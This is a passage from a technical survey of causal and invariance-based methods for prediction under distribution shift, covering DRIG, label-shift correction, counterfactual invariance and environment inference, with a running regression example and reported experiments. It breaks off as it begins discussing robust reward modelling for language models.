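where R_0 is the risk in a reference environment and the weights ω_e add up to 1. With γ = 0, this is least squares on the reference environment, and with γ = 1 it is least squares on the weighted pool. With two equally weighted environments, the reference risk has a coefficient of 1 − γ/2, which is negative when γ exceeds 2. REx also uses negative weights to extrapolate beyond the training environments.

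The guarantee assumes linear equations whose coefficients are the same in every environment. The noise can change in mean and variance, its components can be correlated, and the changes can affect the label or hidden variables. Let S_e = E[εεᵀ] in environment e. The reference environment must have the least noise in every direction, so that S_e − S_0 never has a negative eigenvalue. The DRIG objective then equals the largest risk over all deployment noise whose matrix of second moments is at most

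S_0 + γ · Σ_e ω_e (S_e − S_0)

The parameter γ multiplies the average amount by which the training noise exceeds the reference noise. The proof resembles the one for anchor regression. Each risk is cᵀS_e·c, so the objective has the same form, with this upper limit in place of S_e.

DRIG and anchor regression are identical if the environments differ only in their means and one of them has no shift. If the variances differ too, DRIG can protect against shifts in many more directions. With two environments, anchor regression covers at most two directions, but DRIG can cover all of them if every variable's noise changes.

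If the s = 10 environment is the reference in the running example and the environments have equal weights, DRIG treats the noise in X1 and Y as having variance 10 + 5γ and leaves the noise variance of X2 at 1. The solution is b = (10 + 5γ)/(11 + 5γ) and a = 1 − b. As γ grows, (a, b) tends to (0, 1), the spurious predictor that REx also selects. This predictor is right for growing noise in X1 and Y, the only changes in the training data, but its error is 81 in the reversed environment. If instead s = 10 in both environments and the noise variance of X2 rises from 1 to 3, then b = 10/(11 + γ) and DRIG approaches the causal predictor as γ grows. A large γ therefore leads to the causal predictor only if the environments shift the right variables.

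Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that the DRIG objective can be used to train any model, but that its worst-case theorem covers only linear predictors in linear systems.

### DRIG on cells and patients

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on gene activity in human retinal cells. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others, using 11,485 unaltered cells and ten environments, each from an experiment that altered one of these ten genes. The test environments came from experiments on other, unobserved genes. As γ rose, DRIG's worst-case error fell, levelling off at about γ = 5. Anchor regression showed the same pattern with generally larger errors, and group DRO did worse than both. However, the comparison covers only the 50 of several hundred test environments where least squares fitted to the unaltered cells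 did worst, so it does not show how much accuracy DRIG loses when shifts are mild.

Their other test predicted patients' average heart rate on the third day of intensive care. The training data were 784 patients from four regions of the United States, and the test data were 67 patients from a Boston hospital. DRIG had a lower error than least squares fitted to the pooled training data, while anchor regression and group DRO did not. No training region satisfied the reference assumption, so DRIG can help even when its theory does not apply, although the test set was small.

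Without data from deployment, the choice of γ depends on expert judgement about how large the shifts will be. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest holding out whole environments and choosing the γ that minimises a high percentile of their errors, which works if future differences resemble past ones. Shen and colleagues also propose a version that chooses γ and the environment weights to match the second moments of data from the deployment setting. In the cell experiment, this version needed only a small labelled sample to beat the methods that used training data alone. Unlabelled inputs may not be enough, because in the running example, extra noise in X2 and equal extra noise in Y produce the same distribution of inputs but require opposite changes to b.

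### Causal regularisation without a causal model

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, November 2026) removed the assumptions about linear equations and a reference environment. Its predictor is still linear, so the mean squared error depends only on second moments, which are the averages of products such as X1², X1·Y and Y². The method needs these averages from two environments.

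Let G be the difference between the environments' matrices E[XXᵀ], and let w* be the weights at which the gradients of the two risks are equal. The method minimises

average risk + (γ/2) · (w − w*)ᵀ |G| (w − w*)

where |G| replaces any negative eigenvalues of G with their absolute values, so that the penalty cannot be negative. With γ = 0, this is least squares on the two environments with equal weight. As γ grows, the solution approaches w*. The objective equals the largest risk over all distributions whose second moments stay within a limit that expands with γ in the directions where the environments differ. The assumption has moved from how the data arose to how far the deployment data can stray, and training data cannot confirm that either.

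The limit w* equals the vector of causal coefficients if the environments differ in every feature direction, the average label given its causes is linear and stable, and the average product of each feature with the causal residual is the same in both environments. The last condition fails when the noise in Y changes. In the running example, w* is (0, 1), and the whole path matches DRIG's with γ increased by 1. Berarducci and colleagues simulated shifts in both the label and the features, and estimated a limit of (0.44, −0.92) when the causal coefficients were (1, 0).

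They used the same retinal cells as Shen and colleagues, but tested on all 417 interventions outside the training data. With the full training set of 12,605 cells, least squares had the lower error in 75% of the test environments, mostly by a small margin, while causal regularisation gave larger improvements in a minority. With only 100 cells from each training environment, least squares had the lower error in 23%. Protection against large shifts therefore slightly reduced accuracy in most environments when data were plentiful.

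They chose γ by cross-validation, using the penalty on held-out data as the criterion. With unlimited data this penalty never rises as γ grows, so the rule tends to select the largest γ that sampling error allows. The selected γ therefore reflects how precisely w* can be estimated, but not how large the shifts at deployment will be. In two of their simulations the rule selected 30, the largest value available.

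A final experiment tested whether the method identifies the causes of a sensor's infrared reading in a light tunnel, a physical apparatus with known causal relations. Cross-validation chose a positive γ for 857 of 1,378 pairs of environments. In those pairs, the method correctly excluded 68% of non-causes, compared with 64% for least squares, and found 64% of true causes, compared with 65%. None of the measured variables is an effect of the infrared reading, so the experiment has no counterpart to X2, the kind of feature that misleads least squares most.

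## What if class proportions or the labelling rule change?

IRM keeps features whose relation to the label is stable, but this is only one of three things that a method can hold fixed across environments. If Φ stands for a model's features, they are:

- P(Φ), the distribution of the features
- P(Φ|Y), the distribution of the features within each class
- P(Y|Φ), the distribution of the label given the features

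When the class proportions change in a two-class problem, and a feature carries some information about the label without determining it, the distribution of the label given the feature and the distribution of the feature given the label cannot both stay fixed. Which one can stay fixed depends on whether the feature causes the label or the label causes the feature.

### One feature, two causal directions

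Suppose a feature appears in 80% of positive cases and 20% of negative cases, and half of the training cases are positive. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a positive label given the feature is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. At deployment, the feature appears in 26% of cases instead of 50%, which has two simple explanations.

| | The label causes the feature (a disease and its symptom) | The feature causes the label (an exposure and a disease) |
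|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | P(feature given label) | P(label given feature) |
| Positive cases at deployment | 10% | 35.6% |
| Probability of a positive label with the feature | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Probability of a positive label without it | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Both columns have the same training data and the same unlabelled deployment data, so we can tell which probabilities to use only if we know the causal direction.

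Now suppose the feature is a symptom, and one training environment has 50% positives while another has 10%. The disease produces the symptom in the same way in both, but exact IRM treats the symptom as unstable because the average label given the symptom is 0.80 in the first environment and 0.31 in the second. Discarding the symptom doesn't help, because the best prediction without any features is 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so no representation satisfies the constraint. Grunenwald and colleagues kept class proportions constant in their experiments to avoid this conflict.

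IRMv1 is less strict, because it checks only whether rescaling the scores would reduce the loss. It accepts a classifier that outputs 0.8 with the symptom and 0.2 without it. The effects of a small rescaling cancel out within each class, so the penalty is zero for any class proportions. This classifier still uses the symptom, but in the 10% environment it outputs 0.8 when the symptom is present, although the correct probability is 0.31. Its accuracy there is 80%, compared with 90% for always answering "negative".

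If the training environments are labelled, one remedy is to reweight each to the same class proportions before applying IRM. The probability of a positive label given the symptom is then 0.80 in every environment. But if the feature causes the label, this reweighting makes the probability of a positive label given the feature vary across environments. In the right-hand column of the table, reweighting the deployment data to 50% positives would raise that probability from 0.80 to 0.88.

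### The three conditions in the running example

In the running example, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. P(X2|Y) is the same in both training environments, and the regression weight of Y on X2 changes only because Y varies more widely in one of them. For X2 and Y, this difference between the environments is label shift with a numerical label instead of classes.

| Held fixed in training | Linear predictors that qualify | Best of these | Mean squared error, reversed environment |
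|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the prediction | Zero only | (0, 0) | 20 |
| Distribution of the prediction given Y | Any multiple of X2 | (0, 0.968) | 78.4 |
| Average label given the prediction | (1, 0) and zero | (1, 0) | 10 |

Requiring a feature's distribution given Y to be the same in every environment rules out X1, because the variance of X1 given Y is s/2, which differs between the environments. Ruling out X1 would be right if deployment changed only the distribution of X1 and the noise in Y, but the reversed environment changes how Y produces X2.

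### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out which condition to impose when someone can name the attribute that should not matter. Let Z be that attribute, and let X(z) be the input we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance means that changing Z alone never changes the prediction of the model f:

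f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))

for all values z and z'. For example, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change a prediction of how many readers will find a review helpful.

Ordinary datasets rarely contain both versions of an input, so Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that every counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies and that a designer can test on observed data. The condition depends on how the data arose.

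| How the data arose | Condition on the predictions |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Independent of Z within each class |
| The input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links Y and Z | Independent of Z overall |
| The input causes the label, and selection of examples links Y and Z | Independent of Z within each class |

The last row also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that the part of the input that Z does not affect would be enough to predict Y if selection had not linked Y to Z.

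When the label Y causes the input, requiring features to be independent of another variable Z overall is too strict. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (Bounos, Groisman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Y and Z are correlated, with a strength that varies between environments. The inputs are X1 = Z + noise and X2 = Y − Z + noise. Their sum is Y plus noise, so it is a dependable feature. It is independent of Z once Y is known, but it is correlated with Z overall because Y is. A penalty on overall dependence would discourage the model from using it.

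When the input causes the label, conditioning on the label can create a dependence between variables that are otherwise independent. Suppose a review's helpfulness depends on its quality and on the type of product, and product type also influences sentiment. If a review of an unpopular type of product gets many helpful votes, it is probably well written. Quality and sentiment are therefore related among helpful reviews, even if they are unrelated overall.

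Veitch and colleagues enforce either condition by penalising differences in the distribution of predictions across values of Z. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that these words carried information about Z. The task was to predict the review score, which they treat as a cause of the text. With the within-class penalty, switching the altered words changed only 1.4% of predicted labels. The best result for the overall penalty was 2.8%, and a strong overall penalty greatly reduced accuracy. In another test where the label causes the text, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than ordinary training did.

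These penalties need labels for Z but only one training environment. However, a predictor can satisfy the independence condition without being counterfactually invariant.

Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, ran into this problem with coloured digits. Each digit had two colours of its own in training, and they penalised dependence between the representation and the colour within each digit. At its best stage of training, which they found by checking accuracy on new colours, the model reached about 96% accuracy with familiar, new and swapped colours. Choosing the stage by accuracy on familiar colours instead gave 100%, 80% and 34% respectively. A representation that records only which digit the colour stands for also avoids the penalty, which may be why the model came to rely on colour later in training.

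IRM did no better than ordinary training in a two-digit version of this task. This is probably because each colour belonged to a single digit in every environment, so colour predicted the label perfectly and the IRM penalty did not discourage the model from using it.

### Stable predictions do not guarantee a stable error rate

Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training risk also has the lowest deployment risk of all such predictors. The proof requires the class proportions, P(Y), to stay the same. Within-class stability fixes the average loss in each class, but the overall risk weights these losses by the class proportions. For example, a classifier that is wrong on 40% of positives and 5% of negatives has an error rate of 22.5% when half the cases are positive and 8.5% when 10% are.

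*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same assumption to clinical notes from several sites. In one example, a site first supplies notes that researchers chose because they were likely to mention substance abuse, and later supplies its ordinary notes. A model that recognises the site's writing style then overestimates substance abuse there. When Tan and colleagues compared methods on such shifts, simply removing the correlation between site and label from the training data was a strong baseline.

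### Why aligning features can increase error

Many methods for adapting a model to a new environment train on labelled data from a source environment and unlabelled data from a target environment. They push the representation Φ to have the same distribution, P(Φ), in both. If the class proportions differ between the environments, matching the distributions exactly guarantees errors.

The simplest proof comes from Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, who state it for demographic groups, but the argument also applies to environments. If the features have the same distribution in both environments, the model predicts "positive" at the same rate r in both. In an environment where a share p of cases is positive, the predicted share can differ from p only through errors, so the error rate is at least |p − r|. With shares of 50% and 10%, the two error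 rates add up to at least

|0.5 − r| + |0.1 − r| ≥ 0.4

At least one environment therefore has an error rate of 20% or more, even if the original inputs determine the label perfectly.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that also covers partial alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, a measure of the difference between two distributions that ranges from 0 to 1. Whenever the labels' distance is at least as large as the features' distance, the sum of the error rates is at least

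½ · (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

For perfect alignment with shares of 50% and 10%, this gives only 0.07, so the simpler bound is much stronger in that case.

Alignment can fail even when class proportions are equal. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are distributed uniformly between −1 and 0, with positive labels above −1/2. Target inputs are distributed uniformly between 1 and 2, with positive labels below 3/2. Predicting "positive" between −1/2 and 3/2 is always right. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs aligns the two distributions perfectly, but it places the positives of each environment on the negatives of the other. Any classifier that uses the shifted inputs therefore has source and target error rates that add up to 1.

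Zhao and colleagues also trained an alignment method on pairs of digit datasets with different class proportions. Accuracy on the target dataset rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, even though accuracy on the source dataset kept improving. This fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in appearance, so class proportions may not explain the whole decline. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes matching features within each class instead.

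### Correcting for label shift

Label shift leaves P(X|Y) fixed, so there is no need to discard any features. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the new proportions from unlabelled deployment data and adjust the classifier:

1. Train a classifier on half of the labelled data.
2. On the other half, compute the confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the share of examples with predicted class i and true class j.
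3. Run the classifier on the deployment data and record the share μ_i of predictions in each class.
4. Solve Cw = μ. Each weight w_j estimates the deployment share of class j divided by its training share.
5. Set any negative weights to zero, then retrain with each example's loss multiplied by the weight of its class.

The method works because the classifier's predictions depend only on the input, so if P(X|Y) is fixed, the classifier confuses the classes at the same rates as before. The method also requires every deployment class to occur in the training data and the confusion matrix to be invertible, but the classifier can be biased or inaccurate.

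In the symptom example, a classifier that answers "positive" whenever the symptom is present gives the equations

- 0.4·w1 + 0.1·w0 = 0.26
- 0.1·w1 + 0.4·w0 = 0.74

Their solution is w1 = 0.2 for positives and w0 = 1.8 for negatives, so the share of positives is 0.5 · 0.2 = 10%. Multiplying the old probabilities by these weights and rescaling them to add to 1 gives 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31, the correct value. If the feature is a cause of the label, the method still gives 10%, although the true share is 35.6%.

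Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by testing whether the reweighted training inputs resemble the deployment inputs. This test can expose a violation when the inputs are rich, but not when they consist of one binary feature, because every frequency of that feature between 20% and 80% matches some choice of class proportions.

Small samples also make the estimate noisy. The estimated share of positives is (r − 0.2)/0.6, where r is the share of positive predictions. With 100 deployment cases, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, and about 7% of samples give a negative estimate. If the symptom appeared in 55% of positives and 45% of negatives, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about seven times as large. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), which applies the estimator to class proportions that keep changing, also warns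 that inverting the matrix can amplify small errors.

An older alternative, the expectation-maximisation algorithm of Saerens and colleagues, avoids the inversion. As *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes it, the algorithm starts from the training proportions, uses Bayes' rule to adjust each case's probabilities to the current proportions, averages the results to get new proportions, and repeats. In the symptom example, the estimated share of positives falls from 50% to 35.6%, then 26.9%, then 21.7%, and eventually approaches 10%.

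This algorithm needs calibrated probabilities, so about 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 should be positive, but neural networks are often overconfident. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that with suitable recalibration, and without retraining the classifier, the algorithm outperformed confusion-matrix methods across several datasets. Zhang and colleagues' own method begins with the most confident predictions and updates the proportions one case at a time. It requires only that the top-ranked class is right after the adjustment, and it beat expectation-maximisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

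Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, estimate a range for each weight instead of a single value. In their simulation with 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples, label sets built from single estimates were meant to contain the true label 90% of the time, but did so clearly less often. They instead compute a confidence interval for every entry of C and μ, and keep all non-negative weights consistent with some combination of values in those intervals. These conditions are linear inequalities, so standard software can find the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. They prove that these ranges are never wider than those from an earlier method that carries the intervals through the matrix inversion.

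### When the labelling rule changes

Reweighting cannot help if the same input now has a different correct label. For example, training data from many countries might all follow the transaction-monitoring policy that marks payments above 5,000 units as suspicious. At deployment, the threshold might still be 5,000 or have dropped to 3,000. The training data and the unlabelled payments are the same in both cases, so any method produces the same model for both. Whichever label that model gives a payment between 3,000 and 5,000 is wrong under one of the two rules. More generally, if two possible rules for a yes-or-no label disagree on a share d of deployment inputs, the model's error rate is at least d/2 under one of them.

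Agreement among the training environments is evidence only about the labelling rule they share, so it does not weaken this argument. The same limit appears in Zhao and colleagues' upper bound on the target error, which adds the source error, the distance between the feature distributions, and the average disagreement between the source and target labelling rules. Training can reduce the source error and the distance, but measuring the disagreement requires labels from the target environment.

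The running example shows how much the causal predictor depends on a fixed labelling rule. Suppose the equation for Y becomes Y = −X1 + noise at deployment, with s = 10 and X2 = Y + noise as in training.

| Predictor | Mean squared error, reversed environment | Mean squared error, changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.6 | 1.07 |
| Always zero | 20 | 20 |
| Causal | 10 | 50 |

The causal predictor now does worst, while ERM does well because X2 still tracks Y.

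A change would be detectable from unlabelled deployment data, because the correlation between X1 and X2 flips from 0.69 to −0.69. But the inputs have exactly the same distribution under the changed rule as in the reversed environment, so unlabelled data cannot be used to tell them apart. The best weights are (−1/11, 10/11) under the changed rule and (1/11, −10/11) in the reversed environment, so the best predictions are opposites. Any predictor's errors in the two settings average at least 20, so without labels, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than always predicting zero.

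Labels from deployment resolve the ambiguity quickly. Least squares fitted to 20 labelled deployment examples has an expected error of about 1.02 in either setting, close to the minimum of 0.91. A model with thousands of inputs would need far more examples, unless only a few of the old model's parameters had to change.

Detecting the change can also require labels. Lipton and colleagues point out that a shift in the distribution of a classifier's predictions proves that the data have changed, but the data can also change without one. A new payment threshold changes neither the payments nor the old model's predictions, so a monitor that tracks only inputs and predictions cannot detect it. Someone has to label a random sample of recent cases and compare the error rate with the old one. If the new rule is written down, as with a revised policy or a new clinical definition of sepsis, it may be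 possible to relabel the stored records and retrain without collecting new cases.

It is hard to say how often labelling rules change in practice. The count of tabular shifts by Wang, Liu and colleagues gives at most an upper limit, because it includes every change in P(Y|X), even those caused only by changes in class proportions or by how a site selects its records.

The relation between the stable features and the label can change even when the labelling rule does not. Veitch and colleagues note that this can happen when a hidden cause of the label interacts with those features and becomes more or less common. Learning from the old environment alone is then impossible, just as it is when the rule itself changes.

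## What can be done without environment labels?

Methods that compare environments usually need to know which environment each training example came from. Many datasets lack this information because their sources were merged or never recorded. Inputs and labels alone are generally not enough to identify which features are stable, so a method also needs an assumption or another kind of data.

### Two explanations for the same data

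Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two binary features and a binary label Y. In the pooled data, X1 matches Y 75% of the time, X2 matches Y 85% of the time, and the features are independent given Y. Two different processes, each with two environments of equal size, could have produced these data.

| | X1 is the stable feature | X2 is the stable feature |
|---|---|---|
| How Y arises | Y copies X1 75% of the time | Y copies X2 85% of the time |
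| How the spurious feature arises | X2 copies Y 80% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other | X1 copies Y 80% of the time in one environment, 70% in the other |
| Accuracy of using X1 if the spurious feature matches Y 10% of the time at deployment | 75% | 10% |
| Accuracy of using X2 in the same case | 10% | 85% |

The pooled probabilities are the same under both processes. For example, both features match the label with probability 0.75 · 0.85 = 0.6375 in each. A method trained on only the pooled data therefore returns the same model in both cases, and a model that relies on one feature fails in one of them. Environment labels would show which feature is stable, because only the stable feature matches Y equally often in both environments.

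Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for essentially any pooled distribution, there is another process that produces the same distribution but in which at least one of the original spurious features is stable.

Coloured MNIST follows the first process, with shape as X1 and colour as X2. Lin and colleagues swapped these roles in MCOLOR, where colour has a stable relationship with the label and shape's relationship with it reverses at test. With environment labels, IRM did well on both datasets, reaching 84.7% test accuracy on MCOLOR, compared with 80.1% for ERM.

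### Using a date or location instead

A variable Z recorded with each example, such as its date or location, can remove the ambiguity. Lin and colleagues train one network to sort the examples into environments using only Z, while a second model learns to predict the label. The sorting network maximises an invariance penalty, which measures how much the loss would fall if each environment had its own head. The predictor minimises its error plus this penalty.

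For methods that select features, they prove that this works under two conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

- Once the stable features are known, Z gives no further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some way of dividing the data by Z changes that feature's relation to the label.

If either condition fails, the method can discard a stable feature or keep a spurious one. The first condition rules out any Z that is a direct cause or effect of the label. Checking it requires some knowledge of how the data arose, because nobody knows the stable features in advance.

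In one test, Lin and colleagues trained models to predict house prices from houses built up to 1950 and tested them on newer ones. With the year of construction as Z, their method had a mean squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM with each decade as an environment. In another test, models had to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, with gender as a spurious cue. Their method's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one extra annotation as Z, the same as for ERM, and 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which smiling probably affects, so the first condition may not have held exactly.

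The third test classified land cover from satellite data and used Africa as the test region. Accuracy there was 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate as Z, compared with 58.3% for ERM. According to Lin and colleagues, accuracy was lower with climate than with location because climate itself helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

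Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use no extra variable. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM.
2. Keep this model fixed and divide the training examples into two environments so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

For a confident classifier, the second step can amount to separating the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong. If the reference model for Coloured MNIST uses only colour, colour matches the label in every example of one environment and in none of the other, while shape still matches it 75% of the time in both. The original environments differ much less in how often colour matches the label. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments, although the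 difference is within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%.

If the reference model relies on shape, the same split makes shape look unstable and colour dependable. Creager and colleagues produced this failure by reducing the label noise in Coloured MNIST below 10%, which made shape the better predictor in training. In Lin and colleagues' tests on MCOLOR, EIIL reached 17.8% accuracy, because ERM had learned the stable feature and EIIL discarded it.

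A reference model that mixes both kinds of feature can also fail. In the s = 10 environment of the running example, the error of the ERM predictor f is independent of X1 and X2. The second step puts an example in one environment if scaling f up would improve its prediction, and in the other if scaling f down would. The regression weight of Y on any feature is then 14% higher than before in one environment and 14% lower in the other. X1 looks exactly as unstable as X2, and only the zero predictor satisfies the IRMv1 condition. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that if a split can depend freely on each example's label, some splits make even the stable features look unstable.

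Overfitting causes a further problem, because a network that fits every training label makes no mistakes to split on. Researchers therefore stop training the reference model early, and they usually choose the stopping point with validation examples whose groups they know. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid this requirement with a pair of networks:

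1. Train each network on a different random half of the data.
2. During training, if the network that has not seen an example confidently predicts another class, replace the label with that prediction at random. With two classes and a confidence of 90%, the probability of replacement is 80%.
3. Put the examples that either network gets wrong, judged by their original labels, in one environment and the rest in the other.

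The replacements push both networks further towards whatever they learned first. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the training settings that replace the most labels, so they don't need group labels to make this choice. Across Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, group DRO averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy with these environments and 80.5% with human annotations. Without group labels for validation, EIIL reached 64.5% on Waterbirds and 41.7% on CelebA, compared with 88.1% and 89.1% for XRM.

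EIIL with an ERM reference model assumes that ordinary training relies mainly on the spurious feature, which is likely when that feature is the better predictor. XRM assumes that networks learn the spurious feature faster. Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM's assumption on four versions of Coloured MNIST, and colour is easier to learn than shape in all of them.

| Match with label in pooled data | Stable feature | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Stable feature alone |
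|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM works when shape is stable, even if shape is also the better predictor, but it does much worse than ERM when colour is stable. The upper two rows have the same pooled training data, as do the lower two, so nobody could choose between ERM and XRM from the training data alone.

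### Synthetic environments from one dataset

Yang and colleagues add the assumption that Y = g(X) + ε, where g is the causal predictor and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of g(X). The mean squared error of g is then the same for examples with low predictions and examples with high ones. Reweighting the data according to the prediction therefore creates synthetic environments in which g has the same error.

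It is enough to check the subsets of examples whose prediction is at most some threshold t. For a predictor f with mean squared error R(f), the penalty is the average over t of

(E[(Y − f(X))² · 1{f(X) ≤ t}] − R(f) · P(f(X) ≤ t))²

where 1{f(X) ≤ t} is 1 if the prediction is at most t and 0 otherwise, and t follows the distribution of the predictions. Training minimises R(f) plus λ times this penalty.

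Other predictors may also have zero penalty, so Yang and colleagues need a second assumption, which they call orthogonality: every predictor f with zero penalty satisfies E[f(X)ε] = 0. Expanding the square gives

R(f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²] + Var(ε) + 2E[g(X)ε] − 2E[f(X)ε]

The last two terms are zero, so g has the lowest error of all predictors with zero penalty. The assumption is demanding, because a predictor that uses an effect of Y is usually correlated with ε. In practice, it requires every such predictor to have an error that varies with its prediction, which data from a single distribution cannot confirm.

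Both assumptions can fail in the running example. Within the s = 10 environment, the ERM error is independent of the inputs, so ERM has both zero penalty and the lowest error, and the method selects it for every λ. Yang and colleagues point out that this happens whenever the features and label are jointly Gaussian. In the pooled data, the noise is no longer independent of the causal prediction. Large values of X1 come mostly from the s = 20 environment, so the causal predictor's mean squared error rises from 14.1 at X1 = 0 to 19.0 at X1 = 10.

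If environment labels are available, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty within each environment and average the results. In a Gaussian environment, a linear predictor then has zero penalty if E[f²] = E[fY], which is also the IRMv1 condition. They exclude constant predictors, so this version recovers (1, 0) in the running example.

The method does well in a simulation with one cause, one effect and strongly non-Gaussian noise. ERM's error was 2.9 in training and between 8.9 and 13.9 after three changes to the effect, while the new method's error stayed at about 4.0 throughout. In a nonlinear simulation with a neural network, the new method had a lower error than ERM under every shift, but a much higher one than the causal predictor. When the effect's sign flipped, for example, ERM's error was 3.06, the new method's was 1.84 at best, and the causal predictor's was about 1.

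Yang and colleagues also used the retinal cells and the 50 difficult test environments on which Shen and colleagues had tested DRIG. The table shows the worst error across those environments when the training data included unaltered cells and cells from a varying number of gene-altering experiments.

| Experiments in training data | Least squares | DRIG | New penalty | DRIG and new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
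| 0 | 1.11 | – | 0.74 | – |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The new penalty reduced the worst error by a third without any altered cells. Adding experiments barely improved it, and DRIG did better than it once there were enough experiments. However, Yang and colleagues chose the strength of every penalty by its error on the test environments. With no altered cells, the best λ was always the largest they tried, and they have no rule for choosing it from training data.

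### Pairs that share a label and an identity

Some datasets contain several examples of the same object, such as photographs of one person on different days. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) group examples that share a label and an identity, and penalise the variance of the prediction or the loss within each group. They assume that the label and identity determine the core features of an image, so differences within a group are due to style, such as lighting or posture. Only a small fraction of the examples need a known identity.

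They illustrate the problem with a classifier that detects glasses. In the training data, photographs of people with glasses had lower image quality than photographs of people without glasses. An ordinary network had an error rate of about 2% on similar photographs and 65% when the relation between quality and glasses reversed. Two photographs of the same person wearing glasses, at different quality, show that quality should not affect the answer.

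For a linear model w·x, suppose that two examples in a group differ by Δ. The variance penalty is then

½ E[(w·Δ)²] = ½ wᵀ E[ΔΔᵀ] w

This is a directional Jacobian penalty, with the directions estimated from the pairs. In the running example, suppose some patients have two independent readings of X2 for the same X1 and Y. The predictions within a pair then differ only because of the noise in X2, so the penalty is b². This is the same penalty on X2 that leads to the causal predictor, but here it is obtained without specifying that X2 is spurious.

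The paired examples must share an identity as well as a value of Y. If they shared only Y, the variance would be 7.5 for X1 on average and 1 for X2, so the penalty would be 7.5a² + b² and would fall mainly on the causal feature. The pairs must also vary in the ways that deployment data will. If each person's photographs all come from one camera, they can't be used to learn the effect of changing cameras.

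### Edits that change the label

Pairs of examples with the same label show which changes a model should ignore, but not how it should respond to other changes. Counterfactually edited data provide that information. An editor makes a small change that alters the correct label, such as turning "a gripping film" into "a dull film", and supplies the new label. Kaushik and colleagues applied this idea to text in 2019.

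An edit that moves the features by D and the label by d changes a linear model's residual by d − w·D, as with the shifts discussed earlier. If we require this change to be zero, each kind of edit gives an equation for the weights, w·D = d. The table applies this to the running example, where least squares on the pooled data determines whatever the equation leaves undetermined.

| Edit | Equation | Weights on (X1, X2) | Mean squared error, reversed environment |
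|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0.06, 0.94) | 73.6 |
| X1 and Y rise by 1, X2 stays | a = 1 | (1, 0.48) | 24.6 |
| X2 rises by 1, X1 and Y stay | b = 0 | (1, 0) | 10 |
| X1, X2 and Y all rise by 1 | a + b = 1 | (0.06, 0.94) | 73.6 |

An edit to X1 alone corrects the weight on the cause but leaves considerable weight on the spurious feature. If the edit also changes X2, the model learns nothing from it, because the ERM weights already add up to 1. The same can happen with text when an editor makes an answer both clearer and longer.

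### Both kinds of pair in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. Reward models often favour long or neatly formatted answers, because the answers that people preferred in the training data tended to have these features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called Crome, which adds two kinds of pairs of answers to the training data.

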